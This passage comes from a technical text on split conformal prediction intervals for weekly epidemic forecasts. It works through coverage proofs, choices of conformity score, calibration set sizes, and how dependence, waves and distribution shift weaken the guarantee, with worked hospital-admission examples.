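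Discreteness probably explains part of the excess coverage for RSV. Many days had no admissions, the 95% interval almost always included zero, and RSV had the highest coverage at the 50% level. Discreteness explains less of the excess for COVID-19 cases, which peaked at about 28 a day. The forecasters set k to 25 by hand, along with the size and speed of changes in transmission, choosing values that gave a good visual fit. Estimating these values from the data was possible but would have been too slow for weekly use.

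Errors also came in runs, even though average coverage was high. Early forecasts were slow to pick up the rise in COVID-19, and in a few rounds the forecasts were consistently too high or too low. Each 28-day forecast overlaps with the next three, and all 20 come from one winter, so the coverage percentages are based on far fewer independent tests than there are daily counts.

The English and New Zealand models both build on the renewal equation, but the best 90% intervals in England contained under 75% of outcomes, while the 95% intervals in New Zealand contained at least 97.7%. Part of the difference is that England went through lockdowns and reopenings, while New Zealand's peaks in 2025 were gradual. Much of the rest probably comes from how much scatter and change in transmission each model allowed, which the English team constrained with priors and the New Zealand team chose by eye.

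## Split conformal intervals

Split conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from the model's past errors, so the forecaster does not have to choose in advance how much scatter to allow. It works with any model, including one that gives only a point forecast. Under one assumption about those errors, the coverage guarantee holds even if the model is badly wrong.

### The algorithm

The forecaster divides the past data into two parts and proceeds in four steps:

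1. Fit the base forecaster to the first part.
2. Choose a conformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as the outcome y departs from the forecast made in situation x. The simplest is the absolute error.
3. Compute the scores of the n forecasts in the second part, the calibration set, and sort them from smallest to largest.
4. Take the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. The interval consists of every outcome whose score would be no larger than this threshold.

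The calibration data have to be separate because models usually fit their training data better than new data. A very flexible model might fit every training count exactly, and its errors of zero would give an interval of zero width. The calibration data also can't be used to choose the model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* notes in an exercise that a forecaster who compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the better one loses the coverage guarantee.

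In epidemic forecasting, the calibration set is often recent weeks. *An explainable covariate compartmental model for predicting the spatio-temporal patterns of dengue*, which forecasts dengue in Sri Lanka, computes its 95% intervals from the latest year of forecast errors. Forecasters who refit their model every week depart slightly from the algorithm, because each score comes from a different version of the model.

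### The forecast of 200 admissions again

Suppose the base forecaster predicts 200 admissions for next week, and 19 past forecasts have known outcomes. The score for a forecast f with outcome y is the absolute log error, |log y − log f|, and the two largest scores are 0.42 and 0.60. A score of 0.42 means the count and the forecast differed by a factor of 1.52.

For a 90% interval, k = ⌈0.9 × 20⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the second-largest score, 0.42. The interval contains the whole numbers between 200 × e^−0.42 = 131.4 and 200 × e^0.42 = 304.4, so it runs from 132 to 304. For a 95% interval, k = 19, so the threshold is the largest score, 0.60, and the interval runs from 110 to 364.

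The negative binomial distribution with mean 200 and size parameter 10 gave a 90% interval of 106 to 317. The conformal interval is 172 admissions wide rather than 211, mostly because its lower limit is higher. If that negative binomial were correct, the conformal interval would contain only about 80% of outcomes. But the conformal interval depends on a single past error, the second-largest of 19, and 19 scores are too few to show that the model is wrong. Even if past counts had scattered around their forecasts as the negative binomial implies, the threshold would be 0.42 or less about 8% of the time.

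### Why the interval covers

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every reordering σ leaves the joint distribution unchanged:

$$(Z_1,\dots,Z_m)\overset{d}{=}(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(m)})$$

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable variables can also be dependent. For example, each flu season might have its own typical error size, with errors varying independently around it. One large error then makes other large errors in the same season more likely. The errors within a season are still exchangeable because every ordering of them is equally likely.

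The guarantee requires the n calibration scores and the score of the next outcome to be exchangeable. The counts themselves may rise and fall, but exchangeability of the scores is still doubtful for weekly data. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) rejects conformal prediction for epidemics for this reason.

If the assumption holds, the proof is short. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the next outcome, and suppose that no two are equal. Every ordering of the n+1 scores is equally likely, so the next score has probability 1/(n+1) of taking each rank from 1 to n+1. The interval contains the outcome if the next score is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score. This happens exactly when at most k−1 calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is k or lower. Therefore

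$$\Pr\{Y_{n+1}\in C\}=\frac{k}{n+1}=\frac{\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha$$

Rounding up adds less than one to the numerator, so coverage is also below 1−α+1/(n+1). With 19 scores, coverage is exactly 18/20 = 90% for a 90% target and 19/20 = 95% for a 95% target. With 50 scores and a 90% target, it is 46/51, or 90.2%. Ties between scores can only raise coverage, so the lower bound still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound may not.

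The proof also shows why the formula for k uses n+1 instead of n. With ten past scores, the ninth smallest covers 90% of the past errors. But the next score is equally likely to take any of 11 ranks, so it falls at or below that threshold with probability only 9/11, or 82%. The algorithm therefore uses the tenth smallest score, which gives 10/11, or 91%.

The argument does not depend on the quality of the forecasts. A poor base forecaster has large past errors and so gets wide intervals. The upper bound limits how far coverage can exceed its target, but not how wide the intervals can be.

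### Full conformal prediction

The split method is a simplified version of full conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from 1998. Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002.

Full conformal prediction uses all the data for both fitting and calibration. To test whether a possible count y is an outlier, the forecaster adds it to the data as if it were next week's outcome, refits the model and computes all n+1 scores from that fit. The interval includes y if its score is no larger than the k-th smallest of the others. Checking every count from 0 to 1,000 takes 1,001 fits.

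The split version fits the model only once, but its intervals tend to be wider because the model and the threshold each use only part of the data. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) analyse this trade-off between computation and interval length in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. The split version also accepts any fitted model, whereas the full method requires a fitting procedure that ignores the order of the data. This requirement excludes many epidemic models, such as those in which transmission follows a random walk.

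### How the score shapes the interval

Marginal coverage holds for any score that the forecaster fixes without looking at the calibration data. But the score determines where the interval is wide or narrow, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes choosing the score as the most important choice in applying the method.

Using the absolute error as the score gives every interval the same width. A scaled score divides the absolute error by an estimate of its typical size in that situation, so the width varies with the estimate. The log error makes the width roughly proportional to the forecast. The table shows the three scores for a large and a small forecast. The scaled score uses the negative binomial standard deviation √(f + f²/10), where f is the forecast. The thresholds give all three intervals an upper end of 304 when the forecast is 200.

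| Score | Threshold | Interval for a forecast of 200 | Interval for a forecast of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 104 | 96 to 304 | 0 to 124 |
| Scaled error | 1.61 | 96 to 304 | 8 to 32 |
| Absolute log error | 0.42 | 132 to 304 | 14 to 30 |

An absolute-error threshold from busy weeks gives an interval too wide to be much use in a quiet week. The log error does much better, but its interval for the small forecast is probably too narrow, because the negative binomial's standard deviation is 32% of the mean at 200 but 39% at 20. The scaled score allows for this difference by taking the relative widths from the model and the overall scale from past errors. If the model's variance formula is wrong, marginal coverage still holds, but intervals may cover too often at some counts and too rarely at others.

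All three scores treat overestimates and underestimates alike, but epidemic errors are often lopsided, for instance when a model keeps underestimating growth. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019) suggests signed errors for skewed data. With R = log y − log f, the forecaster calibrates the two ends separately. The upper end uses the ⌈(1−α/2)(n+1)⌉-th smallest value of R, and the lower end uses the value of −R with the same rank. Under exchangeability, the outcome then falls above the interval with probability at most α/2, and below it with probability at most α/2. With absolute errors, the guarantee limits only the total probability of a miss, so all the misses could be on one side.

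Suppose 39 signed log errors range from −0.30 to 0.70, and the second-largest absolute error is 0.62. For a forecast of 200, the 95% interval from signed errors runs from 149 to 402. With absolute log errors, k is 38, so the interval uses the 0.62 error and runs from 108 to 371. Its lower end is far lower than the largest observed shortfall would give, and its upper end is lower than that of the signed interval.

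A drawback of signed errors is that each end of the interval depends on fewer extreme errors. Some methods aim for a compromise. Allain, Da Veiga and Staber (2026), in *Asymmetric conformal prediction with penalized kernel sum-of-squares*, add a penalty that favours symmetry, and they report that allowing some asymmetry helps with small samples and biased models. *Skew-adaptive conformal prediction* (2026) trains another model to predict how lopsided the errors will be in each situation. If the base forecaster supplies quantiles, conformalized quantile regression can adjust them directly.

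### Zeros and ties

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the log error cannot be computed for a week without admissions. Forecasters commonly add one to both the count and the forecast before taking logarithms. This makes almost no difference at high counts. With a threshold of 0.42, for example, the interval around 200 is still 132 to 304. At very low counts, the choice of the constant added affects the interval. Absolute and scaled errors do not have this problem with zeros, and the forecaster just cuts off the interval at zero.

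Many zeros can distort coverage even when the score is well defined. *Bin-Conditional Conformal Prediction of Fatalities from Armed Conflict* (2024) found that split conformal intervals covered zeros far too often and large counts too rarely. Conflict deaths, like disease counts from small areas, include many zeros and occasional large values. The paper's method calibrates separately in seven ranges of the outcome, comparing each candidate count only with past scores from the same range. Coverage came close to the target in each range, with a slight shortfall for large counts, but the intervals were wider on average. An epidemic forecaster might have only a few past weeks in the highest range. With too few scores there, the method can't exclude any count in that range, however large.

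Whole-number counts also produce ties if the forecasts are whole numbers. Suppose 19 absolute errors from a quiet period consist of twelve zeros, six ones and one two. The 18th smallest is 1, so the 90% interval is the forecast plus or minus one admission. If the next error is also 1, the 20 errors are twelve zeros, seven ones and one two. Whichever of them comes last, the threshold from the other 19 is 1. The interval therefore misses only if the last error is 2, which makes coverage 95% instead of 90%.

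Randomised tie-breaking removes the excess. The forecaster draws a number ξ uniformly between 0 and 1, computes for each candidate count y

$$p(y)=\frac{\#\{i: S_i>S_{n+1}\}+\xi\,\#\{i: S_i=S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}$$

and keeps the count if p(y) exceeds α. Here Sₙ₊₁ is the score that y would have, and i runs from 1 to n+1, so the candidate ties with itself. In the example, a candidate one admission away from the forecast has one larger score and seven equal ones, including its own. It stays in the interval if (1 + 7ξ)/20 is above 0.1, which has probability 6/7. Coverage is then 12/20 + 7/20 × 6/7, which is exactly 90%.

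The procedure also removes the excess coverage from rounding k up. But two health departments with identical data and forecasts could then publish different intervals, which would be hard to explain to the public. Randomisation is more useful in research. *Integrating Uncertainty Awareness into Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2023) uses it when comparing methods, so that a difference in width does not simply reflect different amounts of excess coverage.

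### How many past forecasts the method needs

The k-th smallest score exists only if k is at most n, which requires n ≥ 1/α − 1. With fewer scores, the method has no finite threshold and the interval includes every possible count. A two-sided 90% interval needs at least nine scores, and a 95% interval needs 19. Calibrating each 2.5% tail separately raises the minimum for a 95% interval to 39.

Calibrating FluSight's outermost quantiles, which leave 1% in each tail, takes 99 scores, or nearly two years of weekly data. A team that forecasts only during the flu season would need longer. The scores should come from forecasts at the same horizon, because errors usually grow with the horizon. *Assessing dengue forecasting methods*, a comparison of models for Rio de Janeiro, defines its scores separately for each week and horizon.

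Models with memory lose a few more weeks of calibration data. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, note that a forecaster that uses the previous L observations cannot score the first L calibration points.

At the minimum calibration set sizes, the threshold is the largest past error in the set, so one exceptional week or reporting mistake can set the width of every interval until it leaves the set.

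### Coverage with one calibration set

The marginal guarantee is an average over calibration sets, but a forecaster has only one set, and the threshold computed from it may be too low or too high. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the coverage obtained from a single calibration set follows a known distribution.

Let F be the cumulative distribution function of the scores. An interval with threshold S₍ₖ₎, the k-th smallest calibration score, covers a new outcome with probability F(S₍ₖ₎). Applying F to the scores turns them into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so this coverage is the k-th smallest of n uniform numbers:

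$$\Pr\{Y_{n+1}\in C\mid S_1,\dots,S_n\}\sim\text{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k)$$

The formula does not depend on the distribution of the scores. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) connects this result to the tolerance intervals that the statistician Samuel Wilks developed in the 1940s.

For n = 50 and a 90% target, coverage follows a Beta(46, 5) distribution, with a mean of 90.2% and a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. About 43% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, 11% below 85% and 2% below 80%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail gives the risk of a calibration set that gives low coverage.

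The standard deviation is approximately √(α(1−α)/(n+2)), so it shrinks slowly as the number of scores, n, grows. For a 90% interval, reducing it to 2 percentage points takes about 220 scores, or more than four years of weekly data. Reducing it to 1 percentage point takes about 900 scores, or 17 years, and few surveillance systems have run unchanged for that long.

Forecasters can use a higher threshold to guard against a calibration set that, by chance, would set it too low, as *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) describes. With 50 scores, using the 49th smallest instead of the 46th reduces the chance that coverage is below 90% from 43% to 3%. Average coverage rises to 49/51, or 96%, and the intervals become wider.

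This variation also affects how to interpret an evaluation. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that the finite sizes of both the calibration set and the test set matter. If a forecaster calibrates 90% intervals on 50 scores and checks them on 50 independent outcomes, the empirical coverage has a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points, so an observed coverage of 82% would not be unusual even with independent data.

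These figures require independent scores, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. If error sizes differ between seasons, calibrating on one mild season would give a low threshold, and the intervals might undercover throughout a severe season that followed.

### Why the guarantee is marginal

The rank argument assumes that the next forecast is a random member of the whole collection. That assumption may no longer be reasonable once the forecaster knows that admissions are growing quickly, because errors tend to be larger, and therefore rank higher, in weeks of growth.

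Suppose that log errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.15 in quiet weeks and 0.5 in growth weeks, and that a fifth of weeks are growth weeks. With a large calibration set, the 90% threshold is about 0.38. The intervals then contain 99% of outcomes in quiet weeks but only 55% in growth weeks. Marginal coverage is still 90%, and more data would not correct the imbalance.

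Calibrating the two kinds of week separately corrects this. The threshold becomes 0.25 in quiet weeks and 0.82 in growth weeks, so a forecast of 200 gets an interval of 157 to 255 in a quiet week and 88 to 455 in a growth week. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves that this method guarantees coverage in each group if the data are exchangeable. The forecaster has to fix the groups in advance and assign each week using only information available at the time, such as growth over the previous fortnight. Each group also needs its own scores, so if one week in five is a growth week, collecting the 19 growth-week scores needed for a 95% interval takes about 95 weeks.

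Separate calibration works because the record contains many weeks of each kind. The exact growth rate varies continuously, so no value is likely to occur twice, and coverage at every value is then impossible to guarantee without assumptions about the distribution. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* starts with any distribution P of situations and outcomes. Pick one exact situation x, say growth of 23.7%, and any outcome y, however absurd, say 50,000 admissions. Then define a second distribution

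$$P'=(1-\varepsilon)\,P+\varepsilon\,\delta_{(x,y)}$$

which produces the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε and otherwise draws from P. Because P itself gives exactly 23.7% with probability zero, under P′ that growth rate always comes with 50,000 admissions. A method with conditional coverage for every distribution must therefore include 50,000 in its interval at x with probability at least 1−α when the data come from P′.

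But the forecaster can hardly tell the two distributions apart. With 100 past observations and ε equal to one in a million, the odd pair has at most a 0.01% chance of appearing in the record. The method must therefore include 50,000 almost as often when the data come from P. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the probability under P is also at least 1−α. The same reasoning applies to 5 million admissions, or any other number, so the interval has infinite expected length. This holds even if P is well behaved, because the forecaster cannot verify that from the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for inference about the conditional mean and median.

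An epidemiologist would dismiss the jump at 23.7% because outcomes at that growth rate should resemble those at 23% and 24%. Most epidemic models assume this kind of smoothness, so they can give finite intervals for situations that have never occurred.

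## What dependence and changing epidemics do to the conformal guarantee

The coverage proof for split conformal intervals assumes that the next forecast error is equally likely to take any rank among the past errors. Weekly epidemic data violate this assumption in two ways. Errors in neighbouring weeks resemble each other because the same outbreak drives both. The process that generates the data also changes, for instance when a new wave begins, a variant spreads or a health department alters its testing policy.

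Dependence alone weakens the conformal guarantee only to a limited extent, because in a stable process past errors are still representative of future errors, although they carry less information than the same number of independent errors. After the process changes, past errors come from a process that no longer exists, and collecting more of them does not help.

### Dependence in a stable process

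Barber and Pananjady calculate how much dependence can reduce coverage. Their simplest result is for a base forecaster that was trained on separate data, such as another country's records, and predicts each week from the previous L weeks. A record of n weeks then gives n−L past scores, or n−L+1 including the coming week's score.

The switch coefficient measures dependence between scores. Suppose there are ten scores and the tenth belongs to the coming week. Deleting scores 3 to 7 leaves 1, 2, 8, 9, 10. Deleting scores 4 to 8 and moving scores 9 and 10 to the front gives 9, 10, 1, 2, 3. If these two sequences have nearly the same distribution, score 3 is a good substitute for score 10. The switch coefficient is the total variation distance between the two sequences' distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical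 distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

In general, the deleted block has length τ, and the k-th score stands in for the coming one:

$$\Psi_{k,\tau}(S)=d_{TV}\big(\Delta^0_{k,\tau}(S),\,\Delta^1_{k,\tau}(S)\big),\qquad \bar\Psi_\tau(S)=\frac{1}{n-L+1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-L+1}\Psi_{k,\tau}(S)$$

Here S is the sequence of scores, Δ⁰ is the shortened sequence that ends with the coming week's score, and Δ¹ is the one that ends with the k-th score. The coefficient is zero if the scores are exchangeable. If they are dependent, it usually shrinks as τ grows, because a longer gap makes the two remaining pieces closer to independent, so their order matters less.

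Split conformal intervals then satisfy

$$\Pr\{Y_{n+1}\in C\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n-L+1}+\bar\Psi_\tau(S)\right\}$$

The first term accounts for the deletion, since removing τ scores can shift a quantile by at most τ ranks. The second accounts for using past scores in place of the coming one. The deletion is only a step in the proof, and the forecaster runs the ordinary algorithm with every score. If no two scores are equal, a similar formula limits how far coverage can exceed its target.

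Switch coefficients are unfamiliar, but for stationary series, whose joint distribution is the same at every point in time, a standard measure of dependence limits them. The β-mixing coefficient β(τ) is the total variation distance between the real series with a gap of τ weeks and a series in which the part after the gap is independent of the part before it. In terms of this coefficient,

$$\Pr\{Y_{n+1}\in C\}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau+L}{n-L+1}+2\beta(\tau)\right\}$$

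Suppose n−L+1 is 104 (about two years of weekly data), the forecaster uses the last two weeks, and β(4) is 0.01. With τ = 4, the coverage loss is at most 6/104 + 0.02, or about 8 percentage points, so a 90% interval covers at least 82% of the time. A Gaussian autoregression has roughly this β(4) if neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, the best τ is 11 weeks and the loss could reach 17 points.

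These are worst cases, but no proof could improve the formula by more than a constant factor. For forecasters without memory, Barber and Pananjady construct stationary series whose loss is at least (1−α)/4 times the bound. For a 90% interval and a bound of 8 points, the loss is at least 1.8 points. Their series usually consists of independent draws, but with a small probability every score is larger than the one before. The next score then exceeds all past scores and the interval always misses, much as it would if forecast errors grew throughout an accelerating epidemic.

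Most forecasters train on the earlier part of the series they forecast. The first calibration weeks then follow directly after the training data, and the model may predict them unusually well. The proof therefore also drops the first b calibration scores. If m is the number of calibration scores, counting the coming week's, the loss of coverage is at most

$$\min_{\tau,\,b}\left\{2\big[\beta(\tau)+\beta(b)\big]+\frac{L+\tau+\alpha b}{m-b}\right\}$$

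With m = 104, τ and b both equal to 4, and the other figures as before, the possible loss rises from about 8 to about 10 points. The result applies to a model trained once, so it does not cover the common practice of refitting every week.

*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier and much weaker guarantee for short records. Apart from logarithmic factors, its loss grows with √(τ/n) instead of τ/n. For τ = 4 and n = 104, √(τ/n) is 0.20 and τ/n is 0.04. But its method also bounds the share of outcomes covered over a whole test period, and coverage within groups of situations that are not too rare.

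Their simulations suggest that coverage losses are usually far below either bound. For a first-order autoregression, 90% intervals covered more than 89% of outcomes at coefficients up to 0.99. Coverage fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. In minute-by-minute returns of three financial series, with 500 calibration points, coverage was slightly below 90%. A weekly epidemic record is much shorter. At a coefficient of 0.99, a shock takes 69 steps to fade by half, which is most of a two-year weekly record.

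### What stability does not secure

The guarantee for a stable series is still marginal, and misses come in runs when forecast errors are dependent. Suppose the errors follow a Gaussian autoregression with a correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring weeks, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 long-run standard deviations either side of the forecast. If last week's error was two of these standard deviations above zero, this week's error has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the same units. The interval then has only a 53% chance of containing this week's outcome, although its coverage over many years would still be 90%.

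The bounds also require the dependence to fade within a small fraction of the record. Influenza and many other infections are seasonal, and a large winter wave leaves immunity that can affect the next one. If the gap had to be 26 weeks, the first term alone would be 28/104, or 27 percentage points. A series with a fixed seasonal cycle is also not stationary, because its distribution in January differs from its distribution in July.

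The argument still partly holds because the first bound depends on the scores, not the counts. A forecaster who predicts the seasonal rise well can have nearly independent errors even when the counts are strongly seasonal. Two or three winters of data are not enough to verify this precisely, because β(τ) and the switch coefficients are properties of the unknown joint distribution.

### From a trough to a wave

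Suppose a state has had about 50 admissions a week for two years, and the forecaster calibrates 90% intervals with absolute errors. If the counts follow a negative binomial distribution with size parameter 10, the threshold for the absolute error is about 27 admissions. A wave then raises expected admissions to 500, and the base forecaster predicts this correctly. The interval runs from 473 to 527, but the standard deviation of the counts is now 160, so the interval contains about 14% of outcomes.

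Log errors largely correct this, because the standard deviation is a similar share of the mean at both levels, 35% at 50 admissions and 32% at 500. The quiet-period threshold of about 0.6 gives an interval of 275 to 911 around a forecast of 500, which contains about 93% of outcomes. Using log errors instead of absolute errors reduces the total variation distance between quiet-period and wave errors from roughly 0.8 to 0.04, even though the change in the counts is just as large.

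Conformal calibration on past errors cannot remove a bias that appears at a turning point. Suppose the model projects no growth and forecasts 200 admissions in three weeks, but admissions have begun to grow at a rate of 0.25 per week on the logarithmic scale. The expected count is then 200 × e^0.75, or 423. With a threshold of 0.6 on the same scale, calibrated in a quiet period when errors fell on both sides of the forecast, the interval runs from 110 to 364. It contains only about 36% of outcomes, and nearly all the misses are above it.

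If a change in testing policy doubles the share of infections that are reported as cases, the log error jumps by 0.69 in the first week, which is enough by itself to exceed the threshold. A model that starts from the latest count then adjusts to the new level, and its errors may soon return to normal. By contrast, a new variant that keeps changing the growth rate can bias forecasts for many weeks.

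The direction of a coverage error also depends on the phase of the epidemic. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that intervals tend to cover too rarely when the variance is rising and too often when it is falling. A threshold calibrated at the peak of a wave therefore produces intervals that are too wide for the following summer.

### Weighting recent errors

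One response to change is to let old errors count for less. In the method that Barber and colleagues propose, the forecaster gives each past score a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. The coming score gets a weight of 1 and, because it is still unknown, the method treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest t for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,S_i\le t} w_i}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

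Setting every weight to 1 gives the ordinary split method. A common alternative multiplies the weight by a constant ρ for each week of age.

Coverage falls short of 1−α by at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\, d_{TV}\big(S,S^{(i)}\big),\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}$$

where S⁽ⁱ⁾ is the sequence of scores after the i-th and the coming one trade places. If the scores are independent, each distance is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two scores. The bound holds for any data, but it is only useful if scores with large weights come from nearly the same distribution as the coming one. It is also poorly suited to strong short-term dependence, because moving a single score away from its neighbours can change the joint distribution a great deal. Barber and Pananjady's deletion of a block avoids this problem.

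The weights can restore much of the coverage lost when a wave begins. Suppose a forecaster has 104 weekly scores, a wave began ten weeks ago, and every error since then is larger than every earlier error. The ordinary 90% threshold is the 95th smallest score, which is the smallest of the ten wave errors. If errors within the wave are exchangeable, the next one falls below that threshold with probability 1/11, or 9%. With weights using ρ = 0.95, the threshold rises to the second-largest wave error, and coverage is 9/11, or 82%. Four weeks into the wave, the ordinary intervals would always miss, while the weighted ones would cover 60% of outcomes.

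Even the weighted intervals fail at the start of a wave, when no forecast errors from that wave are available. This phase lasts longer at longer horizons, because the error of a four-week forecast is known only four weeks after the forecast is made, plus any reporting delay.

The guaranteed coverage is lower than the coverage in the example. If the distribution changed completely k weeks ago, the coverage loss is at most ρᵏ. For ρ = 0.95 and k = 10, this is 60 percentage points, so a 90% interval is guaranteed only 30% coverage. Under gradual drift, if the total variation distance between two weeks' distributions grows by at most ε per week of separation, the loss is at most 2ε/(1−ρ). If errors are normally distributed and their typical size grows by 2% a week, ε is about 0.01, and the bound for ρ = 0.95 is 40 points.

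Discounting old errors faster would improve these bounds, but only up to a limit. With geometric weights, ρ must exceed 1−α. Otherwise the infinite score assigned to the coming error has more than a share α of the total weight, and the interval is infinite. For a 95% interval, an error from 13 weeks ago must therefore keep more than half the weight of the coming one, even though a wave may have risen and fallen since then.

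Barber and colleagues tested weights with ρ = 0.99 on three simulated series of 2,000 points and on 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states. They used full conformal prediction with least squares regression and a 90% target.

| Data | Coverage, equal weights | Coverage, decaying weights | Width, equal weights | Width, decaying weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, no change | 90.0% | 90.7% | 3.31 | 3.39 |
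| Two abrupt changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 5.99 | 6.83 |
| Steady drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 3.73 | 4.29 |
| Electricity | 85.2% | 89.0% | 0.565 | 0.606 |

When the researchers put the electricity data in random order, equal weights gave 89.9% coverage, so the shortfall came from the order of the data. Weighting recovered most of the lost coverage and widened the intervals modestly. Giving recent data more weight in the regression itself made the intervals narrower than the original ones in all three series that contained changes, with coverage of 89% to 91%. However, the simulated changes were 1,000 steps apart, and with ρ = 0.99 a weight takes 69 steps to halve, which would be far too slow for a wave measured in weeks.

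The basic guarantee does not cover weights chosen after looking at the errors. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) estimates its weights from the data. Its ideal weight for a past score is the probability that the next score takes that value, given the values of all n+1 scores (the n past scores and the next one) but not their order. If the scores are exchangeable, every ideal weight is 1/(n+1). An epidemic forecaster would have to estimate these probabilities from the same short record.

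### Block permutations and rolling residuals

Another approach preserves the order of neighbouring weeks. In *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018) add a candidate path for the coming weeks to the data, fit the model to the combined series and score the path by the size of its residuals. They then treat the series as a circle and rotate it, so that each block of past weeks in turn occupies the final position. The path stays in the prediction set if more than a share α of the rotations, including the original position, give a score at least as large as the path's own.

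With 100 past weeks, a four-week path and non-overlapping blocks, there are 26 rotations. A 95% set therefore excludes a path only if its score is the largest of the 26. If the forecast covers a single week and the model ignores the order of its training data, the rotations compare the last residual with all the others, as full conformal prediction does. Blocks matter when the forecaster wants a joint set for several weeks.

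The method has exact coverage for exchangeable data. For dependent data, Chernozhukov and colleagues need two further conditions. First, the rotations must reproduce the true distribution of the ideal scores, which can be computed only if the true model is known. They prove this condition holds for strongly mixing series, whose distant parts are nearly independent. Second, the fitted model's scores must be close to the ideal scores.

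This second condition removes much of the appeal of conformal prediction. If δ is the estimation error and D the largest value of the score's density, the bound on the coverage error includes 4δ + 2D(δ + 2√δ). For log errors with a standard deviation of 0.35, D is about 2.3, and these terms total about 100 percentage points even when the estimation error is only 0.01. The theorem describes the limit of very long records and is little guide to coverage with two years of weekly data.

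EnbPI, which Chen Xu and Yao Xie introduced in 2021, needs no separate calibration set. It fits many models to random resamples of the training data and predicts each past week with the models whose resamples left that week out. The resulting errors set the width of the interval. As outcomes arrive, the newest error replaces the oldest, so the width adjusts to recent performance without refitting the models. Oliveira and colleagues point out that EnbPI's theory requires a mixing condition and a model that learns the true regression function as data accumulate. A model that omits immunity or behaviour may never learn that function.

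SPCI, which the same two researchers published in 2023, predicts the quantiles of the next error from the latest errors. This addresses the runs of misses in the autoregressive example, where an error of two standard deviations cut the next week's coverage to 53%. However, the forecaster then also needs the model of the errors to be right. In epidemic data, that model would have to learn how errors behave at turning points from the few turning points on record.

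### Leaving out a window

Splitting a short record leaves less data for fitting the model. The jackknife avoids the split by refitting the model without one week at a time and using the error for the omitted week as a score. With time series, these scores can be too small. The model that predicts week 10 has been fitted to data from week 11, which contains information about week 10 that would not be available for a real forecast.

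In *Leave a Window Out* (Jiang, Barber and colleagues, 2026), the forecaster scores week k by omitting week k and the τ weeks after it from the training data, fitting the model to the rest and predicting week k. After doing this for every week, the forecaster fits the model to the full record and sets the interval's width from a quantile of the scores.

In tests on simulated series of 200 points with a 90% target, the ordinary jackknife covered too rarely for several of five forecasting models. Leaving out a window and split conformal prediction both gave coverage near 90% for all five, but split conformal prediction produced much larger prediction regions. On solar power data, the ordinary jackknife's coverage fell well below 90% with a nearest-neighbour model, and leaving out a window brought it back close to the target. None of the tests used epidemic data.

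The guarantee requires a model whose predictions change little when a random block of training data disappears. Let ν be the probability that a prediction's score changes by more than a small tolerance t. For a stationary mixing series, Jiang and colleagues prove that an interval widened by 3t covers with probability at least

$$1-\alpha-5\sqrt{\nu+\frac{2\tau+2}{n}+2\beta(\tau)}$$

With n = 104, τ = 4 and β(4) = 0.01, the loss term exceeds 100 percentage points even for a perfectly stable model (ν = 0). If β(4) were also zero, reducing the term to 10 points would take 25,000 weeks of data. Another result gives a far smaller loss for moving-average processes, in which only a few recent shocks affect each value. For ν = 0 and a sufficiently long window, that loss is (τ+1)/n, or about 5 points here.

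If a single wave provides most of the information about transmission, epidemic models are also less stable than the proof requires. Omitting a block from a quiet summer changes the forecast little, but omitting the weeks around the only peak could change it completely.

### Do these violations rule conformal methods out?

*Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks*, the 2024 thesis that rejected conformal prediction for epidemics, explains that epidemic data are not exchangeable because their statistical properties shift over time and each season brings its own difficulties. The thesis does not test how much coverage conformal prediction would lose.

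This argument is correct about the standard guarantee, but it does not justify dismissing the intervals. Exchangeability is sufficient for coverage but not necessary, and the bounds for stable series show that coverage can degrade gradually as dependence increases. Calibration within a single season can also remain valid when error sizes differ between seasons, although there are few errors to use early in the season.

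The thesis's claim about changing epidemics is better supported. Barber and colleagues state that if the coming week's errors follow a wholly new distribution, neither their bound nor any other method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions. Pooling errors across states or adjusting the intervals after recent misses can shorten the period when coverage fails, but neither can show in advance how large the first errors in an unprecedented wave will be.

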